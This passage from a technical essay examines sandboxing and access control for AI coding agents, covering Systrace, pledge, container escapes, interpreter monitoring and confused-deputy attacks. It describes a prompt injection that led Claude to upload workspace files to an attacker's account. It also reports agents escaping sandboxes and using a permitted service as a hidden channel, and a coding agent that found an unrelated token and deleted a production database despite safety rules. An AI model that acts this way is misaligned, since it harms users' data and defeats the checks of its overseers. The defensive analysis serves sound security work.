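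Someone still had to write the policies, though Systrace could draft one by running a program, recording its system calls and permitting them in future. It could then ask the user about anything new. The company monkey.org, which gave customers Unix accounts, used Systrace to confine more than 200 users and had policies for about 250 programs. The average policy allowed 71 of the several hundred system calls that a Unix system supports, so an attacker who took over one of these programs would have had far fewer ways to attack the kernel.

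However, a policy built from normal behaviour permits whatever the program normally does, including things an attacker can use. The OpenBSD developer tedu (2015) gave the example of `patch`, a program that applies a list of changes to files and normally started the text editor `ed`. A Systrace policy for `patch` would have allowed it to run `ed`, so it probably would not have protected anyone from a malicious list of changes.

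Provos acknowledged this limit. A correct policy confines a program to the operations it needs, but an attacker can still "abuse an application's innate functionality to cause damage". Systrace provided logs for such cases, and monkey.org's installation produced about 350,000 entries for 142 users in two months. System calls also reveal little about a program's internal state. For example, a login service should grant access only after a successful login, but Systrace could not detect whether the login had succeeded.

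Linux, Windows and macOS later built sandboxing into their kernels, partly to avoid the problems Garfinkel had described. The MIT notes recommend placing a check inside the kernel code that carries out the operation, instead of in front of it. Landlock works this way on Linux. The kernel works out which file a path refers to before Landlock applies a rule, so Landlock does not need to work this out itself.

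Intercepting system calls outside the kernel is still a popular way to trace and modify programs, and its problems persist. In *Clair Obscur*, Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues (2025) examined recent tools that rewrite the instructions a program uses to make system calls. They found that these tools could not reliably intercept every call and could corrupt a program's code or data. Their own tool, K23, combines preparation before the program starts with several Linux mechanisms while it runs. Missing a call is more serious for a sandbox than misjudging one argument, because the sandbox never applies its policy to the missed call. A seccomp filter does not need to find the instructions that make system calls, because it runs when the call reaches the kernel.

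### Why OpenBSD moved from Systrace to pledge

OpenBSD, a security-focused Unix-like operating system, included Systrace for more than a decade. In slides from 2015, OpenBSD's founder, Theo de Raadt, explained why the project had never managed to make Systrace mandatory. Policy authors had to think in terms of individual system calls, which made Systrace "not easy to use intelligently". Race conditions also remained for calls whose arguments are pointers to further pointers. This contradicts Provos's claim that replacing the arguments had made evasion impossible.

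De Raadt counted only one success, a sandbox for the part of the remote-login program OpenSSH that handles a connection before the user has logged in. Another attempt was to sandbox `file`, a small program that identifies file types. In the new version, one process opened the files and passed their descriptors to a second, confined process that examined them. Descriptor passing, one of Garfinkel's indirect paths, was useful here. But the Systrace sandbox for the second process took 300 lines of code, according to the OpenBSD slides, and frustration with it led to a replacement called pledge.

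Pledge sorts system calls into groups, which De Raadt had wanted to do since 2003. A program's developer adds a line that restricts the program to certain groups from then on. OpenBSD's manual page *pledge* lists groups such as `stdio` for basic input and output, `rpath` for reading files, `inet` for internet connections and `exec` for starting other programs. Pledge's developers chose the groups by studying what many real programs do. A program can give up more abilities later but can never regain them.

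These groups are coarser than Systrace's rules but closer to what a programmer is trying to do. Looking up an internet address and connecting to a website both use the calls `socket` and `connect`, so a rule based only on the call's name cannot allow one and block the other. Pledge has a `dns` group for address lookups. OpenBSD's standard library marks the sockets it creates for lookups. A program with only the `dns` promise can use marked sockets on the DNS port but cannot make other internet connections.

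Developers can also divide a program into processes with different promises. Beck's *Pledge, and Unveil, in OpenBSD* describes a service that uses three processes to set the computer's clock. One exchanges messages with time servers, another looks up their addresses, and only the third may change the clock. An attacker who takes over the process that reads messages from the internet therefore cannot set the clock directly.

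Pledge also handles refusals differently. By default, the kernel kills a process that attempts an operation outside its promises, so the process cannot continue in a half-working state. This avoids the problem Garfinkel found with unchecked errors, although developers can now choose to have the operation return an error instead.

The Linux developer Kees Cook (2015) noted in *evolution of seccomp* that pledge uses the same ideas as seccomp with less detail, and that programmers could easily build it on seccomp by sorting calls into categories. Both mechanisms are optional, since somebody has to add them to a program. Pledge's coarser groups can also fail to match what a program needs. A talk at BSDCan, a conference on BSD operating systems, compared ways to confine a service that needed write access to arbitrary regions of shared memory, and no pledge group provided that access.

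For agents, pledge's more important limit is that a developer makes the promises before anyone knows what the user will ask. The developer of `rm` can promise that it will never use the internet, but must let it delete files. An agent's shell also has to start many different programs, and pledge leaves each new program unrestricted unless the program that starts it has set restrictions in advance or the new program makes its own promises.

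### What causes container escapes

In a container escape, a program inside a container gains control over the host. Official advisories describe escapes through flaws in the shared kernel and in the software that sets up containers. Other escapes need no flaw, because somebody has given the container too much access.

#### Flaws in the shared kernel

Copy Fail, a bug in the kernel that containers share with their host, became public on 29 April 2026. According to *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Stanescu, 2026), the bug was in a module that gives programs access to the kernel's cryptographic functions. It let an ordinary user become the administrator and could help a program escape a container. Ubuntu first disabled the module and then released a corrected kernel. CERT-EU (2026), which handles security incidents for EU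 institutions, advised administrators to start with machines that run containers in clusters and those that automatically build and test software.

A system call filter could also protect against Copy Fail. Docker (2026) reported that its default settings had let containers open the type of socket that leads to the faulty module. Docker Engine 29.4.3 blocked that socket type, which protected containers even on machines with unpatched kernels. The filter only had to block a part of the kernel that few programs need, without analyzing what a program was doing.

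Filters are less useful when ordinary programs depend on the faulty code. Whittaker (2026), in *Ubuntu Container Escape Vulnerability Gets Public Exploit Before Kernel Patch Arrives*, described a flaw in the code for Unix-domain sockets, which programs on one machine use to communicate. The kernel could keep using memory after releasing it. Blocking these sockets would break a lot of legitimate software, so the practical remedy is a corrected kernel. Linux developers published the fix on 6 August, but Ubuntu was still preparing its own update on 23 September, the day after a security company released a working attack.

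Such flaws are not rare. Between 30 April and 11 July 2026, Ubuntu announced on its blog five Linux kernel bugs, including Copy Fail, that could each let a local user gain additional privileges.

#### Flaws in the container runtime

A container runtime is the program that creates a container's private view of the system and starts the first process in it. Docker, Podman and Kubernetes all use one called runc by default. It must run with administrator rights on the host while handling files that the container's author may control, so mistakes during setup can be serious.

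In February 2019, runc's developers fixed a flaw that let a process in a container overwrite the runc program on the host. Since then, runc has protected the copy of itself that it runs. In January 2024, they fixed another flaw, in which runc left open a file descriptor for a host directory when it started the container's program. The corrected version closes such descriptors and checks that the program's working directory is inside the container.

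Three more runc flaws became public in November 2025. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025), from the foundation that supports Kubernetes, explains that all three let a container bypass runc's limits on writing to special kernel files. While runc was setting up a container, a symbolic link could redirect it from a harmless file to a sensitive one. OSV's *CVE-2025-31133* (2025) records that in one case runc had not sufficiently verified the source of a file it was attaching to the container. Versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 fixed the flaws. CNCF also recommends mapping the container's administrator to an account without special rights on the host, so that an attacker who escapes has less power there.

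These are the race conditions and link problems that Garfinkel had described 22 years earlier. Other runtimes, including crun and youki, had similar flaws. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) reports that one of the three existed because the fix for a different runc flaw from 2019 was incomplete. Fixing one case is evidently easier than ensuring that no path can change between a check and its use.

#### Excessive grants

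Some containers can control the host because of their configuration. Docker has a background service that usually runs with administrator rights and creates and manages containers when other programs send it instructions through a control socket. Developers sometimes expose this socket inside a container, for example so that a build tool can start more containers. Any program in that container can then use the service to create a new container with access to the host's files. No software update will help, because the service is working as designed. The remedy is to keep the socket out of the container or put a proxy in front of it that accepts only a few kinds of request.

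Running a Docker container in privileged mode is similar, because it removes most of the restrictions that normally separate the container from the host. The remedy is to grant only the abilities the program needs. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a 2026 benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, found that advanced models, when told to try, could reliably escape from containers with common configuration mistakes of this kind.

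### What a separate kernel improves

gVisor and virtual machines both put another kernel between the program and the host. The table compares their effect on each cause, assuming that any containers run inside the virtual machine.

| Problem | With gVisor | With a virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in the Linux kernel | The program's calls go to gVisor's own kernel, so most host bugs are out of reach | The program may take over the guest kernel, but needs another bug to reach the host |
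| Bug in runc | gVisor uses its own runtime, which could have other bugs | An escape from the container ends inside the virtual machine |
| Access to the host's Docker control socket | No protection if the configuration passes the socket through | No protection if the configuration passes the socket through |
| Harmful use of a permitted file or server | No protection | No protection |

Neither boundary is perfect. A virtual machine still exchanges data with its host, for example through a simulated network card, and the host code that handles this exchange can have bugs. AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026) describes one such bug, which became public in October 2026. A guest can save work by having the host calculate a packet's checksum, and the guest specifies where in the packet the result belongs. The host's kernel didn't compare this position with the rest of the packet, so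 it could overwrite data that it had already checked. The fix makes the kernel validate the position first.

The bug was in the host's network code, not the hypervisor, and had been in Linux for about 18 years. On test machines, the researcher who discovered it ran a program with administrator rights on the host. The researcher also used it to read memory from hosts at Vercel, a cloud company that runs customers' code in virtual machines. AlmaLinux warned that companies offering sandboxes for code were among those most at risk.

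Even so, a virtual machine is considerably safer than an ordinary container, because an attacker who exploits one of the more common kernel bugs controls only the guest. The attacker then needs a second, rarer bug to reach the host.

None of these repairs prevents a program from misusing access that the sandbox allows. *A comparison of Unix sandboxing techniques* gives the example of a word processor that an attacker has taken over. A good sandbox can stop it from searching the user's folders for private keys, but the word processor may still corrupt the documents it produces.

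## What do interpreters and shell built-ins hide from process-level rules?

A harness or sandbox can also restrict which programs an agent may start. Such a process-level rule might allow `ls` and `python` but refuse `rm`. An administrator who sees that `ls` has started has a fair idea of what will happen, because `ls` does little except list files. If `python` has started, the administrator knows almost nothing about what will happen, because Python runs whatever script it is given.

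In the tidy-up example, a ban on `rm` would make the original command fail. The model might then delete the `.tmp` files with a few lines of Python, because that is another ordinary way to do the job. When Python starts, a process-level rule can check only the program's name and arguments. The command `python task.py` looks the same whether `task.py` deletes files or adds up numbers.

Rules about files and network connections do not have this weakness. A Landlock rule against removing files would stop the Python script just as it stops `rm`, because both make the same kind of system call. But these rules, like Systrace's, apply to single operations and not to the script's purpose.

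*PEP 578* (Dower, 2018), a proposal that became part of Python 3.8, describes two problems for tools that monitor Python from outside. One is "auditing bypass". A company might monitor every use of `curl`, a program that fetches web pages, and miss the same request when a script makes it with Python's own download function. The other is "limited context". A network monitor may report that something has started listening on port 5678, but not which process or what its program was doing at the time.

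### Commands that start no process

A shell runs some commands, called built-ins, without starting another program. One of these is `cd`, which changes the working folder. Every process has its own working folder, so a separate `cd` program would change only its own, not the shell's. The shell therefore makes the `chdir` system call itself. A monitor that watches only for new processes receives no event, and a ban on starting a program called `cd` does not block the built-in.

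Changing folders is harmless in itself, but it can affect which files later commands act on. Suppose an agent enters the folder `drafts` and runs `rm summary.txt`. In another session, it enters `final` and runs the same command. If the monitor records only program names and arguments, its records of the two sessions are identical, although one deleted a draft and the other the finished summary. Recording the working folder with each process start would distinguish them.

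Script interpreters can also hide activity from process-level rules. *Building a Detection Foundation Part 3 PowerShell and Script Logging*, by the security consultancy TrustedSec, describes a payload that ran entirely in the memory of PowerShell, Microsoft's shell and scripting language. Windows recorded no further process starts, and no files appeared on the disk.

### Why matching the text of a command is a weak substitute

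The harness could instead check the text of each command against a list of permitted patterns. But the shell transforms the text before acting on it. It replaces variables with their values, expands wildcards such as `*.tmp` into lists of files, and removes quotation marks. It also determines whether the first word refers to a built-in, a program or a shortcut the user defined.

`ls $REPORTS` lists whichever folder the variable `REPORTS` currently names, so the same text can have different effects at different times. `ls notes` and `ls "notes"` have the same effect even though their text differs. To predict what a command will do, the harness would have to interpret it as the shell does, using the shell's current variables and the current contents of the disk. Janus's developers made mistakes when they reproduced much simpler kernel behaviour. Researchers have reported several coding agents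 whose allowlists approved commands that did things the lists were meant to prevent.

Antivirus companies have had similar trouble with scripts. Microsoft's *How the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) helps you defend against malware* describes how they first searched files for known malicious text, and malware authors responded by writing scripts that assembled the text while running. Antivirus programs then began to emulate parts of the scripting language, but this was unreliable because a language offers too many ways to build a piece of text. They also began to look for signs of disguise, but some disguised scripts look so much like ordinary ones that a rule against them would block too much legitimate software.

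Better analysis cannot remove the problem entirely. If a checker could always determine whether a script would delete a file, it could also be used to determine whether any program finishes. For any program P that only performs calculations, we could write a script that runs P and then deletes a file. The script deletes the file only if P finishes, so the checker's answer would also show whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P. The same argument applies to checking whether a script sends a message or reads a password.

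A checker can still block every harmful script by refusing any script it cannot prove harmless. In Basin and colleagues' terms, it would be sound but not transparent, because it would also refuse some harmless ones. How many harmless scripts it refuses depends largely on the language. Python and shell scripts are hard to analyse because they can construct new code as they run.

### Scanning and logging scripts on Windows

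An interpreter has information that outside monitors lack, because it must eventually have the code in a form it can run. In 2015, Microsoft's *Advances in Scripting Security and Protection in Windows 10 and PowerShell v5* announced the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI), which uses this information. Just before running a script, an application uses AMSI to pass the plain code to the installed antivirus program, which returns a verdict. This works even for code typed at a prompt and never saved to a file.

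While a macro runs in Microsoft Office, Office records the macro's calls to Windows functions and the data it passes to them. If the macro attempts a call that Microsoft considers high-risk, Office pauses it and sends the recent record to the antivirus program for scanning. If the program judges the macro malicious, Office closes the session.

*Defensive Technology* (2024) explains that AMSI works only if the application requests the scan and the security software supports the interface. PowerShell, Microsoft's older script hosts and Office all use AMSI, but Microsoft states that it does not currently support Python or Perl. On Windows, AMSI could therefore scan a coding agent's PowerShell scripts but not its Python scripts.

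Microsoft's Raymond Chen wrote in *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2024) that AMSI "is not a security boundary". AMSI makes it harder for malware to enter a process, but its protection depends on nobody having already compromised the process that requests the scan. The antivirus program can also misclassify the code it receives. In *Participatory Extensible Security* (2026), ericlaw, who works on Microsoft Defender, hoped for a successor that would give scanners more context about the content. For an agent, that context would include the user's request.

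Windows can also restrict a computer to approved code, including scripts, but Microsoft's promise covers scripts only when the script host cooperates. It also excludes bypasses that use an application the policy permits, such as an interpreter on the allowlist.

PowerShell's script block logging records code for later investigation but does not stop it from running. If an administrator turns the feature on, PowerShell writes each script block, its basic unit of executable code, to the event log before running it. When a disguised script unpacks itself, the log receives both the disguised and the plain version. Microsoft's *about_Logging_Windows* warns that the log may capture passwords used in scripts, so it recommends encrypting the entries and keeping the decryption key on another machine.

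### Python's audit hooks

Python's counterpart is the audit hook, a function that Python calls just before certain events, such as compiling text into code, importing a module, opening a file or connecting to a server. Python passes the hook each event's name and details. For a file, the details are its path and how the program will open it. For a web request made through Python's standard library, they include the full address and the data to send, whereas Claude Code's proxy by default checks only the server's name.

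A hook can record the event, raise an error that cancels the operation, or end the process. The proposal also introduced a separate hook for files that Python opens to run. The kernel handles reading a script the same way as reading a spreadsheet, but Python can distinguish the files it is about to run as code. This second hook does not cover code that a program builds in memory, so Dower recommends using both kinds. Benchmarks with no hooks attached ran between 1.05 times faster and 1.05 times slower than before, so the events barely affect performance for users who do not need them.

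Someone has to write the hooks and decide what they should refuse. Dower intended them mainly for logging, and explains that developers had tried many times to build a sandbox inside Python and had always failed. A sandbox must withhold certain functions from untrusted code, but Python needs those same functions to run normally. For example, Python has to turn text into code when it imports a module from source, and a script has too many indirect ways to reach the functions that do this.

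Python's developers made the warning more explicit in 2022. The documentation change *gh-87604* states that hooks "are not suitable for implementing a 'sandbox'", because malicious code can easily disable or bypass hooks added from within Python. Hooks installed in a customised interpreter before startup are harder to remove. Both kinds apply only inside Python, so they do not cover other programs that a script starts.

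### Asking the Linux kernel about a script

On Linux, a file's permissions specify whether users may execute it, but corbet (2020) points out in *From O_MAYEXEC to trusted_for()* that this control works only some of the time. If a user enters `./script.sh`, the kernel checks the script's execute permission before starting the interpreter. If the user enters `sh script.sh`, the kernel checks only whether the user may execute `sh`. The shell then reads the script as data and runs it even if the script lacks execute permission.

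Linux 6.14, released in 2025, gives interpreters a way to close this gap. An interpreter opens the script and uses the `AT_EXECVE_CHECK` option to check whether the kernel would allow the file to execute, without running it. According to *Script execution control* (Salaün, 2024), the check covers the file's permissions, any ban on executing files from that disk, and the rules of additional security modules. The interpreter should pass the kernel a descriptor for the open file instead of a path, so that nobody can substitute another file in between.

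Two settings tell an interpreter what to do with the answer. One concerns script files, and the other concerns commands that a user types or passes directly as text. The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* describes the four combinations:

| Restrict files | Deny direct commands | What the interpreter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Run everything, but still make the check so that administrators can log the answers |
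| On | Off | Refuse script files that fail the check, and accept direct commands |
| Off | On | Run any script file, and refuse direct commands |
| On | On | Refuse both |

Direct commands need their own setting because there may be no file for the kernel to check. Salaün argues that secure systems should be able to forbid them, since the interpreter cannot reliably determine where the text came from.

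The kernel cannot force an interpreter to request the check, so each interpreter's developers have to add it. The system's standard C library also needs changes, because programs load additional code through it. Adoption has been slow. In the Python forum thread *Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture)*, a contributor who wanted to add the check found no sign of progress on other interpreters except an open request for Perl. Someone replied that adding it to the standard version of Python was not being considered at the time, partly because users would expect a level of security that the project lacked the staff to promise. In June 2026, Soss was still proposing that musl, a C library used by some Linux systems, add a function for making the necessary system call.

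The check determines whether the system's policy permits a file to execute, not what the script does. According to the documentation, it makes sense only if all executable code is trusted and nobody can tamper with it. Salaün adds that the check is too late to help once malicious code is running. There is also a race condition, because someone might change the script after the check but before the interpreter has read it. In August 2025, Salaün proposed that the kernel prevent such changes, but the kernel developer Christian Brauner rejected the proposal, saying the work belonged in the interpreters.

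These conditions suit a server that runs a fixed set of scripts much better than a coding agent, which constantly writes new ones. If an administrator lets files in the agent's workspace execute, anything the agent writes there will pass the check. If the administrator doesn't allow this, the agent cannot test its own code. Many harnesses also pass commands directly to the shell as text, which the second setting would block.

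### Writing actions in a language that a compiler can check

Developers can restrict the language the agent writes in instead of trying to analyse arbitrary scripts. PowerShell has a restricted form called ConstrainedLanguage mode. Microsoft's *Review Windows PowerShell and AppLocker* explains that this mode keeps the core scripting features and the modules supplied with Windows, but limits access to arbitrary code and to the objects of .NET, Microsoft's software library.

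*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by checking each piece of an agent's code before any of it runs. It uses Scala, a programming language in which every value has a type, meaning a kind such as whole number or text. A compiler can check that a program uses every value consistently with its type.

In LACUNA, a developer writes an ordinary Scala program with gaps for the model to fill. Each gap has a task in plain English and the type of result it must produce. When the program reaches a gap, LACUNA sends the model the task, the type, the surrounding code and a list of the available variables and functions. The model returns a snippet of Scala, and the compiler checks it as if the developer had written it at that point. If the snippet passes, it runs. Otherwise, LACUNA sends the compiler's error messages back to the model, which can try again a limited number of times.

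In one example, the program holds a balance of 100 and asks the model to subtract 50 and return the new balance as a whole number. The model's snippet subtracts 50 but returns a sentence. The compiler rejects the whole snippet before it runs, so the balance stays at 100. If Python had run the same steps without this check, it would have changed the balance before anyone discovered the error.

The compiler is consistent with Turing's result because it checks only narrow properties that it can always decide, rather than predicting everything the snippet will do. This means it rejects some harmless snippets, such as one that mentions an unavailable function on a line that would never have run.

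An optional feature called capture checking also limits what a snippet can affect. A capability here is a value that a program must hold to do something, such as read a file or use the network. The compiler tracks which capabilities each piece of code can reach. A snippet with a capability for reading files but none for the network can read a file but cannot send it anywhere, even if a prompt injection has led the model to try. The snippet also cannot store the capability for use after the developer's program has moved past the snippet.

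For the tidy-up, a developer could provide one function that lists the folder and another that deletes only `.tmp` files. The compiler would then reject any snippet that tried to delete the report. It would still accept one that deleted the interview notes, whose name misleadingly ends in `.tmp`, because code can be well-typed without being correct, as Zhao and colleagues point out.

Two features of Scala can get around the capability rules. Reflection lets a program find and call functions by name while it is running. The other feature lets it start an outside program, whose actions the Scala compiler cannot check. Zhao and colleagues recommend a "safe mode" that forbids both, and say that without it one should treat a snippet as ordinary untrusted code. Safe mode would considerably restrict a coding agent, which spends much of its time running outside programs such as test suites and package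 installers. A developer would have to provide a Scala function for each of them, and the compiler still could not check what the outside program did.

#### What the tests of LACUNA found

Zhao and colleagues first tested the checker without a model, on about 400 combinations of developer code and snippets. It accepted the valid snippets and rejected the faulty ones.

Zhao and colleagues then tested LACUNA on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult questions that an agent answers by searching a fixed collection of documents. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the compiler rejected 8.6% of snippets, and the agent averaged 0.7 retries per question and answered 27.1% of the questions correctly. They conclude that the checks do not reduce accuracy, but they compared only different models within LACUNA, so the test cannot show how an ordinary agent would have done.

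A second benchmark, τ²-bench, did include that comparison. It consists of 392 customer-service tasks in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, LACUNA solved 76.0% of the tasks and an agent that made ordinary tool calls solved 90.0%. The difference is about 55 tasks, though the paper describes the results as "on par". It was largest in the retail tasks, where LACUNA solved 58.8% and the ordinary agent solved 80.9%. The compiler rejected 22.4% of the snippets in the retail tasks.

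With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, LACUNA solved 29.1% of the tasks and the ordinary agent solved 33.2%. The compiler's rejection rate ranged from 3.2% of snippets in retail to 89% in telecommunications. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models write Scala worse than Python partly because they have seen less of it in training, and expect stronger models to do better. A rejected snippet does no harm, even if the model is weak, but the agent makes no progress either.

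The last test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants prompt injections in an agent's tool results. Each agent received only the capabilities its task required. The attacker succeeded in 7 of 949 trials with Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 1 of 949 with o4-mini-high. The test compared LACUNA only with other defended systems, so it does not show how many attacks LACUNA prevented. Zhao and colleagues note that the compiler does not block an attacker who persuades the model to misuse a capability the task needs.

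## How can an allowed tool, file or website be used for a forbidden purpose?

Long before language models existed, programs misused access they legitimately needed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The compiler was in a system folder called SYSX, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and stored them in a file in SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files in that folder.

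SYSX also contained the company's billing records. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found a problem with each. Blocking the compiler from writing to other folders would stop users from sending output there, which they had good reasons to do. Blocking it from writing to SYSX would be wrong too, because some users might have legitimate access to that folder. Checking only for the billing file would leave the other sensitive files in SYSX unprotected. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong only when Tymshare granted the licence.

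The compiler was meant to use the user's permissions to write the debugging output and the licence to write the statistics. But a request to open a file contained only the file's name, so the compiler could not indicate which authority it was using. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy.

Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two, and some needed authority over things other than files. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, each of which identifies a file and carries permission to write to it, like an open file descriptor on Unix. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it, and could not make the compiler write to it just by giving its name.

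### Why an agent with valid credentials fits the pattern

A coding agent usually runs under its user's account and can use many of the user's files, passwords and network connections. It also reads text written by other people, such as web pages, emails and the documentation of software it installs. If a prompt injection in this text leads the model to request a command, the kernel receives system calls from the user's account, just as it would if the user had wanted the command.

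Capabilities are less effective for agents than they would have been for the compiler. The compiler received authority from two parties, and its programmers knew in advance which output belonged in which file, so they could have matched each output with the right capability. An agent may receive all its authority from one user but read instructions from many people. Its model chooses which capability to use during the task, based on everything it has read, so an injected instruction can lead it to use a valid capability for an attacker's purpose.

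Rajani, Garg and Rezk developed the first formal definition of a program that is free of confused deputy attacks in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They related it to information-flow integrity, which requires that untrusted inputs do not influence trusted results. Some defences for agents try to enforce this requirement by labelling data with its source.

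Sometimes it is unclear whose instructions an agent should follow. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to read their emails and carry out the tasks in them. The senders can then direct the agent with the user's permission, although the user probably did not mean to give them access to everything the agent can reach.

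### An upload through an approved domain

The invented example of 1,000 uploads to one storage host closely resembles a real flaw in Cowork that an outside party found and reported to Anthropic.

Cowork's egress proxy allowed connections to `api.anthropic.com`, the address programs use to access Anthropic's services. Cowork's agent needs it to reach the model. The address also accepts file uploads, and each upload goes to the account whose secret key is sent with the request.

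In the reported case, the user's workspace contained a malicious file with hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and uploaded them with the attacker's key. The proxy checked the destination, found it on the allowlist and let the request through, so the files reached the attacker's account. Anthropic concluded that the sandbox had "worked perfectly" even though the data was exfiltrated.

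Hardy's capabilities would not have prevented this. The attacker was entitled to store files in that account, and the key both identified the account and carried permission to write to it. The attacker lacked access to the user's files, and Claude supplied it. A suitable rule therefore has to cover both where the user's data may go and who may write to the account.

Anthropic fixed the flaw with a second proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic to Anthropic's own services. When a Cowork session starts, its virtual machine receives a token, a secret string that identifies the session. The new proxy passes only requests that carry this token, so it can distinguish wanted uploads from harmful ones and reject those made with anyone else's key. It also blocks request headers that could make the server fetch data itself.

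Anthropic put the new proxy inside the virtual machine because that is the only place where a request can be tied to a particular Cowork session. Anthropic could not run the proxy's check on its servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as a request from any other program. An upload with the attacker's key would look like an ordinary customer storing a file. However, an attacker who gains administrator rights in the virtual machine could probably disable the proxy more easily than they could disable a proxy on the host.

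Anthropic now recommends treating each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because permitting a domain permits every function the domain offers. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a list of places Claude could contact. Adam and colleagues make a similar point about social media. An agent that has seen private data can safely read a post on a site but should not publish one there, and a rule that checks only the domain can only allow both or block both. The session token solves this problem for Anthropic's own services, but other permitted domains would need their own rules.

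Anthropic also concludes that defences in the model could not have helped, because there was nothing unusual for them to detect. This is convincing for the February exercise, in which the user submitted the attacker's prompt, but less so here, because defences against prompt injection are supposed to detect instructions hidden in a file. They still miss some attacks. On a benchmark of prompt injections, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases when they could adapt over 100 attempts.

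Shared folders and internal services can have unexpected uses too. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Pillar Security reported in July 2026 that coding agents had written files inside permitted folders, and that trusted programs outside the sandbox later ran them. Cursor and OpenAI then fixed their products, while Google rated two findings as hard to exploit and did not patch them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents in the company's internal training and evaluations had used a permitted package service as an unapproved message board and as a route to the internet.

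### Two permitted tools and one leaked key

Data can also leak without an attacker. Adam and colleagues at Brown University describe a user who asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an older one, and later to publish the project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent copies the file with its file tool and publishes the project with Git, the standard program for managing versions of code. If the file contains a secret key, the agent publishes the key too. The researchers observed this with Claude 4.5 Haiku.

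The user requested both steps. Copying the file leaks nothing by itself, and publishing the project would have been safe if the file had contained only display settings. Garfinkel's two confined processes, one able to read secrets and the other able to use the network, leaked data in a similar way. A fixed sandbox could prevent the leak by blocking all network access, but then the user could not publish anything and would probably switch the sandbox off.

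The researchers propose giving each tool call its own restrictions. This involves two steps:

- **Analysing the tool's code in advance.** A program examines every path the code could take and lists the possible effects, such as writing files or sending data over the network. It looks mainly for familiar library functions, because system calls alone reveal too little about the effect.
- **Restricting each effect when the tool runs.** The analysis may establish that a tool writes files, but it usually cannot tell which ones, because the model supplies the path later. The tool's developer therefore wraps each file or network operation in a small sandbox, which receives new settings with every call.

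The analysis also verifies that the developer has used these sandboxes wherever necessary and that the tool cannot change their settings. A policy engine on the user's side then decides whether to allow each call and which settings to send. In the GitHub example, the engine can cut off Git's network access or hide the configuration file from Git. If it hides the file, the agent can still publish the rest of the project.

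If a tool runs on someone else's server, the user also needs proof that the server is running the code the program analysed. Special hardware can provide this proof, but it adds another requirement for tool developers.

Adam and colleagues tested a prototype on recordings of three agent sessions. One was the GitHub example, another involved saving a key in a local file, and the third involved a tool that secretly reported how people used it. Each session had a version the user would want and a version with an unwanted effect.

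| Protection | Wanted versions allowed | Unwanted versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around all the tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with a sandbox for each effect | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Six cases are too few to estimate how often the method would fail in practice. The test also left out the hardest part, choosing a policy, because an "oracle" always supplied the prototype with a suitable one. The sandbox could withhold the configuration file only because something had already determined that the file contained a secret. Adam and colleagues suggest that another language model could write the policies, which would make the protection depend on that model's judgement.

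The prototype works for tools written in Rust, a language whose strict rules make programs easier to analyse. Many agent tools are written in Python or JavaScript, where the analysis would have to reject more harmless calls. The analysis also cannot examine the shell commands and web services that a tool uses, so only the sandboxes can restrict these.

### A token created for another purpose

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation software for car rental businesses. Both PocketOS and Railway, the company that hosted the database, published accounts of the incident.

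In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Crane gives the customer's side. Crane was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk. To do this, it searched for a token that Railway would accept and found one in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database and backups, and a single request deleted them all.

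PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but the token could also delete volumes. Similarly, Tymshare gave the compiler a licence so that it could write one statistics file, but the licence covered everything in the folder.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The request carried a valid token, so Railway's API treated it like a request from any customer's script and deleted the volume immediately. But customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since added the same delay to its API.

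Crane wrote that Railway did not let customers restrict tokens at all. Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. He acknowledged that the website had not made this choice clear and that the token in this case had the widest access available. A token limited to the staging environment might have saved the database. But these settings only limit where a token works, and Crane also wanted to limit what it can do, for example by letting it manage web addresses but not delete anything.

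PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, and its customers spent a Saturday reconstructing bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the missing data from separate backups. Crane had also given the agent written safety rules. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model replied that it had broken the rules and had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That reply is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because the model wrote it afterwards.

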